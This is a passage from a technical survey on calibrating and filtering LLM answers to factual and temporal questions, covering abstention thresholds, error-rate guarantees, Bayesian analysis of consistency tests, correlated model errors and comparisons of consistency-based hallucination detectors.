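error rate among answers shown = E / (C + E).

Judging a model that can decline to answer requires both its accuracy on the questions it answers and the share of questions it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and fewer than 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. The second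 model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only its most confident 5%, so a fair comparison has to hold the share answered fixed.

Raising the cut-off normally lowers both the share of questions the system answers and the share of those answers that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues show this for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, using a score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning. When the system answered 45.5% of the questions, 39.4% of its answers were wrong, compared with 22.6% when it answered 24.7% of the questions.

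Llama gets only 26.3% of the dated news questions right. Even if a score perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, Llama could answer at most 26.3 / 0.8, or about 33%, of the questions with an error rate of 20%. The four tests are far from perfect, so the realistic share is much lower.

Choosing the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate within the target, among labeled answers scoring at or above it, tends to accept too many answers. Many cut-offs have a true error rate near the target, and this method tends to pick one where the labeled sample happened to contain few errors.

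Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, measured the problem by randomly splitting labeled answers 100 times, each time setting the cut-off on one part and checking it on the rest. They used Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given. With a target error rate of 15%, the actual rate averaged 16.6% and exceeded the target in 67 of the 100 splits.

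Adding a small safety margin doesn't always fix this. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which a published rule with such a margin has a true error rate of 20.8% against a target of 20%. The excess is small, but they calculated it exactly, so it isn't due to chance in one sample.

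A safer method is to estimate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors in the sample. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring answers are all correct. The observed error rate is 0, but a true error rate of 14% would still produce 20 correct answers in a row about one time in twenty. With 95% confidence, a developer can therefore say only that the error rate is at most about 14%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) builds its cut-offs from upper bounds of this kind, because a model can be confident but wrong, so the raw score doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

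The safer method answers fewer questions. In the CoQA experiment, a method based on such a bound missed the 15% target in only 3 of the 100 divisions, but it answered 35.4% of the questions, compared with 55.8% for the obvious method. Going by the reported figures, about 68% of Llama's CoQA answers were right before any filtering. Accuracy before filtering is much lower on dated news questions.

Lin and Dong also tested a rule of their own, which did better with more labeled examples. On average across Llama and a similar-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 30.8% of CoQA questions with 100 labeled examples and missed the 15% target in 26% of divisions. With 1,500 examples, it answered 48.0% and missed the target in 12% of divisions. Tightening the target to 5% cut the share answered to 11.6%, and in 16% of divisions no cut-off qualified. These figures need some caution because the rule,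 as printed, would reject every answer at a 15% target unless at least six answers tied for the best score. The experiments presumably used a variant.

When models have to answer from memory, a guaranteed cut-off can reject almost every answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with a 20% error target. Their less restrictive certified method accepted 0.4% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 5.8% from Qwen3-8B. It accepted more from two models with 32 billion parameters, at 39.0% and 23.3%.

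The scores had AUROCs of roughly 0.8, so poor ranking doesn't explain the low shares. The guarantee depends on a margin, which is the share answered multiplied by the gap between the target error rate and the actual one. A system that answers 60% of questions with 6% errors has a margin of 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.06) = 0.084. One that answers 5% with 10% errors has a margin of only 0.005, which is very hard to distinguish from zero with a limited number of labels. The same difficulty would probably arise for Llama on dated news questions, because so few of its answers are right.

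A cut-off that works on one set of questions may also fail on another. On TriviaQA, Terven and colleagues' selector answered an average of 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. They then applied the selector to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, without readjusting it. The selector still beat the simpler filter, but the system would have scored higher by never answering.

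Their scoring rule is a convenient way to choose a cut-off when mistakes are harmful. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and declining to answer scores 0, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. If an answer has probability p of being correct, showing it scores p − t on average, so it's worth showing only if p is greater than t. For an answer that the temporal tests mark "correct", p is about 0.40 or 0.33. If p is 0.40, the answer is worth showing only if a wrong answer does less than about two thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good. If p is 0.33, the limit is about half, and few people asking factual questions would accept either ratio.

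### Cost and reach

The four tests require four extra answers from the model, so each question takes five calls instead of one, or 15,000 calls for the 3,000 questions. Writing the reversed questions or judging whether two answers match may take more calls. The relativized, repositioned and undated questions can run at the same time as the original. The reversed question contains the model's first answer, so it can only run after the original, and the user waits for roughly two answers in a row.

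The temporal tests take less computation than some alternatives and more than others. Lin and Dong sampled ten extra responses per CoQA question to measure uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. A probe has to be trained once on labeled answers, but after that it adds very little computation per question. The temporal tests need only the text of the replies, while a probe needs the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

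The effort of running the tests also has to be compared with that of looking answers up. At an accuracy of 64.9%, the tests would send 57% of the news answers for a lookup and still let 259 of the 737 wrong ones through. When a model is wrong this often, looking up every answer would make more sense than running the tests. The tests are easier to justify when most answers are right and lookups are slow or expensive, but the published result doesn't cover a model that is usually right.

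The tests also apply to only some temporal questions. Wallat and colleagues restricted them to questions that end in a year. Questions like "Who was prime minister when the Berlin Wall fell?" and "Who is the prime minister of Pakistan?" have no year to move or delete. A program could first change "when the Berlin Wall fell" to "in 1989", but the tests would then depend on that date being right. When the program can't build the tests, it should record the answer as unchecked, so that nobody mistakes a missing score for a pass.

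## When is agreement evidence of truth?

Agreement between answers can't prove that they are right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who agree throughout a test may have got everything right or everything wrong, whereas two who disagree on a question can't both be right. Disagreement can therefore limit how accurate the experts could have been. For example, GPT-4 and the researchers who built MT-Bench, a dataset for comparing chatbots, each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for one side, a win for the other or a tie. From only how often each of them gave each verdict, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that at least one of the two must have been less than about 46% accurate on one of the three kinds of pair.

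The temporal tests therefore depend on a statistical claim, that right answers survive rewriting more often than wrong ones do.

### How far a pass should move the estimate

Let p be the base rate, a₁ the share of right answers that pass a test, and a₀ the share of wrong answers that pass it. Out of all answers, a share p·a₁ are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)·a₀ are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing answer is right is therefore

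p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

This is Bayes' rule. For Llama 3.1 8B on the news questions, p is 0.263, and about half of its right answers survived relativization, so a₁ is about 0.5. The table shows what a pass would mean for 1,000 answers at different values of a₀.

| Share of wrong answers that pass (a₀) | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance that a passing answer is right |
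|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 132 | 74 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 132 | 221 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 132 | 369 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 132 | 516 | 20% |

If wrong answers pass as often as right ones (a₀ = a₁), a pass leaves the estimate at the base rate. If wrong answers pass more often (a₀ > a₁), a pass lowers the estimate. This could happen when the test removes the year from the question, if a model that doesn't know the answer gives the most famous name with or without the year.

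The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A pass multiplies the odds by a₁/a₀, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − a₁)/(1 − a₀). An easy test is informative mainly when an answer fails it. For example, if 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones pass the positioning test, a pass raises the estimate only from 26.3% to 27.4%, but a failure lowers it to 15%.

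The survival figures that Wallat and colleagues report for each test cover only answers that were initially right, so they give a₁ but not a₀. Their combined result gives a rough lower bound on a₀. On a balanced set, the accuracy of a single test is (a₁ + 1 − a₀)/2. If a₀ were 0.1, relativization alone would be 70% accurate, which is better than the 64.9% that all four tests achieved together. A well-fitted classifier shouldn't do worse with four scores than with one of them. So if the questions were comparable, a₀ for relativization is at least about 0.2, and an answer that passes is at most 47% likely to be right. If the combined accuracy was really 57.5%, that limit drops to 34%. This test probably can't reach the 64% in the top row of the table on this model.

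### Four tests are not four witnesses

Suppose passing either of two tests doubles the odds that an answer is right. If the tests are independent given correctness, passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the other among right answers or among wrong answers. Passing both then quadruples the odds, which raises the probability that the answer is right from 26% to 59%. If the tests always agree, the second pass adds no information and the probability rises only to 42%. Passing four such tests would raise it to 85% if they were independent given correctness, but still only to 42% if they always agreed.

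A second test can lower the estimate. Suppose 264 of 1,000 answers are right, and half of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones pass the first test. That leaves 132 right and 184 wrong, so 42% are right. Suppose half of the remaining right answers then pass the second test, but 80% of the remaining wrong ones do, because wrong answers that pass after one rewrite tend to pass after another. That leaves 66 right and 147 wrong, so the estimate falls to 31%. A further test helps only if it separates right from wrong among the answers that have passed so far.

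The temporal tests are probably not independent, because they all test the same model on the same fact. In both relativization and positioning, the model has to name the same club for the same year. Reversal differs most because the model has to give a date.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a similar problem among language models that judge which of two responses is better. They made ten judges by giving five open-weight models two kinds of prompt each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, they calculate an effective number of independent judges:

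n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this level of correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were individually 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The formula describes how noisy the average of the votes is and doesn't predict how often the majority is right, so these numbers can't simply replace the four in "four tests".

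The evidence is mixed on whether one model with two prompts shares more errors than two different models do. On one dataset, the error correlation between two judges built on the same model was 0.08 lower than between judges built on different models, and on another it was 0.19 higher. The two prompts asked for the judgment in different formats, a bigger change than moving a year to the front of a question.

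### Wrong answers that pass everything

Suppose a share s of the wrong answers passes every test, however many the developer adds. After any number of passes, the right answers still in the running make up at most p of the original total, and the wrong ones make up at least (1 − p)s. The estimate therefore can't rise above

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

If 26.3% of a model's answers are right (p = 0.263) and 20% of its wrong answers pass every test (s = 0.2), an answer that passes every test has at most a 64% chance of being right. Raising that ceiling to 90% would require s to be below 0.04. For a model that gets 80% of its answers right, the ceiling is 95% if s is still 0.2. But s could be higher for a more accurate model, because the errors that remain could be the ones it repeats more consistently.

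Reaching the ceiling would require every right answer to pass every test, but half of Llama's right answers fail relativization. If right answers passed each of the four tests half the time, independently, only 6% would pass all four, compared with at least 20% of wrong answers. An answer that passed all four would then be at most 10% likely to be right, well below the base rate. Right answers probably do better than this in practice, since a well-known fact should survive several rewrites. But requiring more passes can still lower the share of right answers among those that remain, because it filters out right answers while consistent wrong ones stay.

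### What the calculation takes for granted

Treating a pass as evidence that an answer is correct assumes that the rewrite keeps the question's meaning. If it doesn't, correct answers fail and a₁ drops. Ordinary rewording can change the meaning as easily as a change of date can. In one published example, Llama-2 13B had to rewrite "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?", to which the answer is saliva in the mouth. It produced a long question about which part has "the most significant logic-based influence" on breaking food down before nutrients are absorbed. The new question omits "first", and the small intestine is now a better answer than saliva. Removal and reversal change the meaning by design, so their scores need a separate justification from labeled data.

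For agreement to be evidence of truth, errors must also be spread across different wrong answers. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* describes a related result from formal epistemology, that agreement among witnesses raises the probability of truth only if the witnesses have some credibility of their own.

Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses who don't confer. If both witnesses are guessing, a suspect they both name is guilty 10% of the time, the same as before they spoke. If each witness is right 20% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, a suspect they both name is guilty 36% of the time. But if each witness is right 20% of the time and always names the same innocent lookalike when wrong, a suspect they both name is guilty only 6% of the time. Their agreement then makes the suspect less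 likely to be guilty than before they spoke, even though the witnesses are just as accurate and still don't confer.

Some language models seem to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those questions, although the companies have announced no connection between them. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. These comparisons are between different models, so they only suggest what a single model does when a program repeats a question.

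Multiplying the effects of several passes also assumes that the tests fail for different reasons. A developer can check this by examining right and wrong labeled answers separately. If wrong answers that pass relativization pass positioning more often than other wrong answers do, the developer shouldn't multiply the two effects.

Finally, live questions have to resemble the ones used to fit the classifier. If they don't, the base rate, a₁ and a₀ may all be different. A wrong answer about a footballer's club could be any of hundreds of clubs, while a wrong answer about which of two parties won an election can only be the other party. Errors can vary much less in the second case, so a₀ is likely to be higher.

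### Why rewording can give calibrated confidence

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) offer a theory of why agreement across reworded questions might measure a model's confidence. They reworded multiple-choice questions ten times each, gave the rewordings to three small open-weight models, and took each model's most common answer to each question. They measured confidence as the share of rewordings that produced that answer.

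Their proof covers the case of two possible answers, A and B. Let m be the model's internal score for A minus its score for B. The model's own probability for A is then

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

If the score difference m is 1.1, for example, the model gives A a probability of 75%. The experimenters had the model always give its more probable answer, so repeating the identical question would produce A every time and never reveal the remaining 25%. Each rewording of the question shifts the score difference by some random amount ε, and the model answers A whenever m + ε is above 0. If ε follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on 0, the chance of that is exactly 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the example, 75% of the rewordings would then produce A, so counting answers recovers a probability that the company running the model may not disclose.

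The share of rewordings that produce A depends on how much they shift the model's score. If they shifted it half as much, 90% would produce A, and if they shifted it twice as much, 63% would. The researchers therefore had to tune how much the rewordings varied. They chose a setting that balanced accuracy and calibration, and making that choice requires labeled answers. They also found that the curve was roughly logistic in the case they plotted.

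The method recovers the probability the model itself assigns to an answer, which can be badly wrong. If a model gives 95% to a wrong answer, the theory predicts that 95% of rewordings will produce that answer. So agreement is calibrated only if the model's internal probabilities are.

The experiments only partly fit the theory. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mistral-7B's internal probabilities had an ECE of 0.252 and an AUROC of 0.741, while agreement across rewordings had an ECE of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.847. If agreement just reproduced the internal probabilities, these figures would match. The lower ECE may be explained by a second result from the paper, that extra randomness pulls confidence toward 50%, which helps when a model is overconfident. But pulling every score toward 50% doesn't change their order, so it can't explain the higher AUROC.

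One possible explanation is that the rewordings created errors that are easy to detect. Mistral's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.2%, perhaps because some rewordings destroyed the question's meaning, as Yang and colleagues suggest. If confusing rewordings turn a right answer wrong, agreement will probably be low. Detecting many such errors raises AUROC without making the system more useful.

The best rewording method had a higher AUROC than the internal probabilities in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but lower accuracy in eight. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it penalizes inaccuracy as well as poor calibration. The internal probabilities had the better Brier score in seven of the nine combinations.

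The temporal tests avoid this loss of accuracy because they keep the original answer and use the rewrites only to score it. But the theory is hard to apply to them because it assumes random shifts that average out to zero, while relativization consistently pushes answers toward error. Removal and reversal also change the question itself, so their results can't be treated as noisy measurements of one underlying score.

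### Why agreement rates can't fix accuracy on their own

It would be convenient to estimate a₀ and a₁ without labels, and statisticians have worked on this kind of problem for decades. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their algorithm estimates the true responses by giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, then re-estimates each observer's reliability from those responses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

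The method assumes that the observers' responses are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption.

It's easiest to see why something like this is necessary with yes/no questions. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, consider two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂ that are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

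a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Suppose two sets of answers agree on 80% of questions. Each set could be wrong on 10% of questions, with no errors in common. Each could also be wrong on 40%, with both wrong on 30%, or even wrong on 90%, with both wrong on 80%. The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, so we couldn't tell which is true by collecting more unlabeled questions.

Adding classifiers doesn't solve this. Four classifiers give 11 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, but there are 15 unknown error rates, one for each of those groups and one for each single classifier. With any number of classifiers, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so the system has infinitely many solutions.

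Assuming independent errors removes most of the unknowns. With three classifiers, the first one's error rate then follows from the three pairwise agreement rates:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If the agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the right-hand side is 0.64, so e₁ is either 0.1 or 0.9. Both values fit because making every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right doesn't change the agreement rates. Platanios and his coauthors rule out 0.9 by assuming that every classifier does better than chance.

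One study estimated classifiers' accuracy from how often they agreed, using NELL, a system that learned facts from the web. NELL used several classifiers to decide whether a phrase named, say, a river. One classifier used nearby adjectives, another used nearby verbs, and others used spelling or surrounding phrases. The designers had tried to keep the errors independent, but pairs of classifiers still erred together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Estimates that assumed independence were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range.

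The researchers did better by choosing, out of the infinitely many solutions, the one with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers, this reduced the average gap to 0.5 points. On classifiers that matched brain scans to passages of a novel, the same approach was off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. The method can work well, but that depends on how close the errors are to independent, which can't be determined from the unlabeled data.

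Logical rules can sometimes supply the missing information. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used rules such as "nothing is both a city and an animal" in a later paper, also titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Most phrases name neither, so flipping every answer would label most phrases as both, which the rule forbids. "Only one person is prime minister at a time" is a similar rule about dates, but using it would require asking about several people or years, which the four query-only tests don't involve.

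Having more than two possible answers also helps, provided errors are spread across the wrong ones. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Dawid and Skene's method to nine small language models. It proves that with at least three options, every model's reliability can be worked out from the pattern of agreement, even if all the models do worse than chance. The proof requires independent errors, at least three models whose accuracy differs from chance, and wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. If most of the models favored the same wrong answer, the method could identify that answer as correct and underestimate the reliability of the models that got the question right.

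The method can be useful even when these assumptions don't hold exactly. On 1,560 questions, it reached 76.9% accuracy, 2.0 points better than the best single model and about as good as the same method with reliabilities measured from labels. But a solution that fits the agreements well can still be wrong. When each model gave only one answer per question, a degenerate solution fit the data better than the sensible one.

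Calibration has the same problem. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example with a classifier and a single unreliable annotator. In one version, the annotator says "yes" for 80% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. In another, the figures are 90% and 10%, and the share of cases that are true at each level of the classifier's confidence is slightly different. The two versions predict exactly the same annotations, but the classifier's expected calibration error is 0.125 in one and 0.156 in the other.

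A developer using the temporal tests would learn more from a modest number of labels than from a lot of unlabeled agreement. Llama would get roughly 200 of about 270 labeled news questions wrong. If 20% of those wrong answers passed relativization, the estimate of a₀, the share of wrong answers that pass, would have a margin of error of about ±5.5 percentage points. Taking a₁, the share of right answers that pass, as 0.5, the developer could estimate that a passing answer is between about 41% and 55% likely to be right.

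### False timelines can be consistent too

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a related result about a method that looks for knowledge inside a model. The method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It then trains a probe to assign each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. The training has no labels and only tries to make this quantity small:

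(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the two a probability of 0. The hope was that few things inside a model besides knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

But any yes/no property of the question satisfies these conditions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two values always add up to 1 and one is always 0, so the total is zero, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that any probe can be changed to give any set of verdicts without changing its score.

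The proofs don't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether movie reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes perfectly predicted which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional expert called Alice. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

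A similar argument applies to the temporal tests, although they compare written answers instead of internal activity. A model that places every Oscars ceremony a year too early can pass relativization, positioning and reversal with a wrong answer. Asked which film won Best Picture in 1994, it names *Forrest Gump*, which won in 1995. It names the same film when the year comes first (positioning) and, if it takes the present year to be 2026, when the question uses "32 years ago" (relativization). Asked when *Forrest Gump* won, it answers 1994 (reversal).

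A model that applies one timeline consistently will pass these three tests, whether the timeline is true or false. If the model looks up the year in its timeline, rewriting the date without changing the year can't change the answer. If it looks up the answer in the same timeline, the dates it finds must include the year in the original question. So the tests can detect a model that has no stable timeline or can't use the one it has, but not one that consistently applies a false timeline.

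## Do time-based tests add anything to other consistency checks?

A model with no stable timeline may also change its answer when asked the same question again. If it does, a developer could catch the same errors by repeating questions, which requires no rewriting of dates and also works on questions without dates. So time-based tests are worth building only if they find errors that general checks miss, or find the same errors with fewer calls to the model.

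Nobody appears to have compared the four temporal tests with a general consistency check on the same temporal questions. One reason may be that researchers who study confidence often remove questions whose answers change, because the answer keys go out of date. *Shared Doubt* (2026), for example, uses a language model to filter out questions such as "who is the ceo of apple". Piryani and colleagues list confidence about time among the unsolved problems for future systems. For now, any comparison has to rely on how each check works and on experiments with other kinds of question.

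### What each check changes

Resampling agreement, often called self-consistency, asks a model the same question several times and measures how often its answers match. The answers can differ because the model assigns probabilities to many possible next words at each step, and the program picks one by chance. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. Suppose a program asks ten times which team Corradi played for in 2006, and gets "Manchester City" seven times and "Parma" three times. One common score is the share of replies that give the most common answer, which is 0.7. Another is the share of pairs of replies that match, which is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 0.53. Both scores fall when the model is guessing and its answers vary, but they stay high when it assigns one answer a high probability, whether or not that answer is correct.

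Semantic entropy starts from the same samples but first groups the replies by meaning. In the version that *DYNAMICQA* (2024) describes, a second model judges whether two replies mean the same. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of replies in each group, the spread is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose the seven Manchester City replies were four of "Manchester City", two of "Man City" and one of "Manchester City F.C.". If the program treats each spelling as a separate answer, H is 1.28. If it groups them, H is 0.61. H would be 0 if all ten replies named the same club. Grouping therefore keeps different names for the same club from being counted as uncertainty. But *DYNAMICQA* points out that a model's answers can vary either because it lacks knowledge or because it has conflicting knowledge. Corradi played for both clubs in 2006, so the answers here vary because two are true. Grouping also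 doesn't help when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

Paraphrasing rewords the question, for instance to "For which club did Bernardo Corradi play in 2006?" It can expose an answer that depends on one phrasing, even when the program always takes the model's most probable words. Added context puts an irrelevant sentence before the original question, which can change an answer in which the model has little confidence. A fifth method turns the model's answer into statements, such as "Corradi played for Manchester City in 2006" and its negation, and asks the model to accept or reject each one. This can catch a model that produces an answer but doesn't accept it when asked directly.

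All of these leave the year in place.

### An irrelevant sentence before the question

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested added context on a large scale, using a score they call cross-contextual consistency, or C3. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote short sentences on the same topic that neither helped nor contradicted the answer. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" came before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019.

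Each model answered the original question 30 times and the question with an added sentence 30 times, at a temperature of 1. Let pₐ be the share of original replies that give answer a, and qₐ the share that give it after an added sentence. For short answers, the score is essentially

C3 = 1 − ½ Σ (pₐ − qₐ)²,

where the sum runs over all the answers that appear. A model that gives the same answer all 60 times scores 1. One that switches completely from one answer to another scores 0.

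The table shows averages over the 16 models in the main experiment, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

| Benchmark | AUROC, resampling | AUROC, C3 | ECE, resampling | ECE, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.393 | 0.166 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.225 | 0.160 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
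| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.142 | 0.072 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.131 | 0.110 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.382 | 0.338 |

Of these benchmarks, SimpleQA is the most similar to the temporal questions. On it, C3 separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than resampling did, but it was much better calibrated. Resampling scores were far too high because models often repeated their wrong answers, whereas adding a sentence changed many of those answers. Asking the models how confident they were did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.490.

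On SimpleQA, however, resampling had the higher AUROC for 5 of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1. On the statistics questions, both methods were only a little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues found many statistics questions that models got wrong in the same way with or without the extra sentence, which suggests shared misconceptions. With only four options, a wrong answer may also be more likely to recur by chance.

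The added sentence doesn't need to be carefully written. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the sentences, the AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.833. Random snippets of web text gave an AUROC of 0.801, still higher than resampling, but raised the ECE to 0.247.

The study's paraphrasing figures look unreliable, though. On SimpleQA, it reports an AUROC of 0.773 and an ECE of 0.411 for paraphrasing, which would make paraphrasing worse than resampling. But on SVAMP, the ECE for paraphrasing is exactly 0.015 higher than for resampling for all 16 models, and the AUROC is exactly 0.020 lower. On SimpleQA the gap varies between models, but within each model all four published measures get better or worse by the same amount, to within 0.001. Separate measurements wouldn't line up like this, so the paraphrasing figures shouldn't count as evidence, and the rest of the study should be treated with some caution.

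The printed formula for C3 is also odd because it would give a perfect score of 1 to a model that scatters its guesses evenly over the same ten names in both conditions. The published scores can't have come from this formula if both methods used the same rule for matching answers. For Llama 3.2 3B on SimpleQA, the formula would give an average of at least about 0.33, but the reported calibration errors imply an average of at most about 0.20. A simpler score counts how often a reply to the original question matches a reply to the altered one, so scattered guesses score low. It did about as well as C3 on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.813 and an ECE of 0.155.

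For Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the 14.9% result, C3 had an AUROC of 0.806 on SimpleQA and resampling had 0.750. The four temporal tests had roughly 0.575 or 0.649, depending on how one reads that result. The comparison isn't fair, because the questions were different and C3 used 60 replies per question while the temporal tests used five. Wu and colleagues also counted a question as correct if at least half of the model's replies were right, whereas the temporal tests predicted whether one particular reply was right.

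Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tested a check that needs only one extra call, so the computation it requires is closer to that of a time-based test. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, they asked text-davinci-003 about 2,000 factual questions, then asked again with the start of the answer already written, using phrases such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". The second answer was consistent with the first for 83 to 90% of right answers and 33 to 48% of wrong ones. Confident phrases worked about as well as doubtful ones, so adding a phrase seems to matter more than whether it expresses confidence or doubt.

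On a balanced set, those rates would make this one check 70 to 75% accurate, which is better than either interpretation of the result for all four temporal tests. The comparison is again loose, because the model is old, people judged whether the answers matched, and they accepted partial matches. Joo and colleagues also left out questions whose answers change over time, such as the current version of iOS.

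### Asking the model to accept or reject a statement

MetaQA, by Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question in a short, complete sentence.
2. It writes several restatements of that sentence and several negations.
3. It judges each new statement separately, replying "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
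4. The program gives each expected reply 0, each opposite reply 1 and each "Not sure" 0.5, then averages the results.

If the model's first answer is right, it should accept the restatements and reject the negations. Suppose there are five of each, and the model rejects two restatements and accepts one negation. Three of the ten responses conflict with the first answer, so the average score is 0.3. MetaQA flags answers that score 0.5 or above, so it doesn't flag this one.

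MetaQA detected wrong answers better than SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the question and measures how well the new replies support the original one. The comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on 1,582 questions. Averaged over three datasets, MetaQA's precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) was 0.04 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model, and its recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged) was 0.14 to 0.43 higher. For Mistral-7B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT.

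The set includes 155 questions from FreshQA, a dataset that mixes stable facts with ones that change slowly or quickly. On these questions, MetaQA flagged 47% of GPT-4o's wrong answers with a precision of 0.60, and SelfCheckGPT flagged 24% with a precision of 0.57. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a temporal comparison, but it doesn't test whether the model used a date in the question.

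SelfCheckGPT was probably at a disadvantage. It needs varied replies, but the researchers ran every model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes replies nearly identical. They report that SelfCheckGPT did best at 0.5 in early trials. A wrong answer that appears ten times at 0.1 might vary at a higher temperature. The results therefore show that testing altered statements can find errors when resampling produces little variety, but they don't show which method is better when each runs at its best setting.

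MetaQA also overlaps with the temporal tests, because one of its restatements swaps the subject and object of the sentence, much as reversal swaps what is given and what is asked. But MetaQA only requires the model to recognize the fact, which is easier than recalling it, so fewer correct answers should fail. The drawback is that a model can accept a false statement about which it has no information, whereas reversal requires it to produce a date.

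### How often wording alone changes the outcome

A paraphrase check works only if the paraphrases keep the question's meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested for this with unusual care in *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that the rest asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a separate model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People who examined about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

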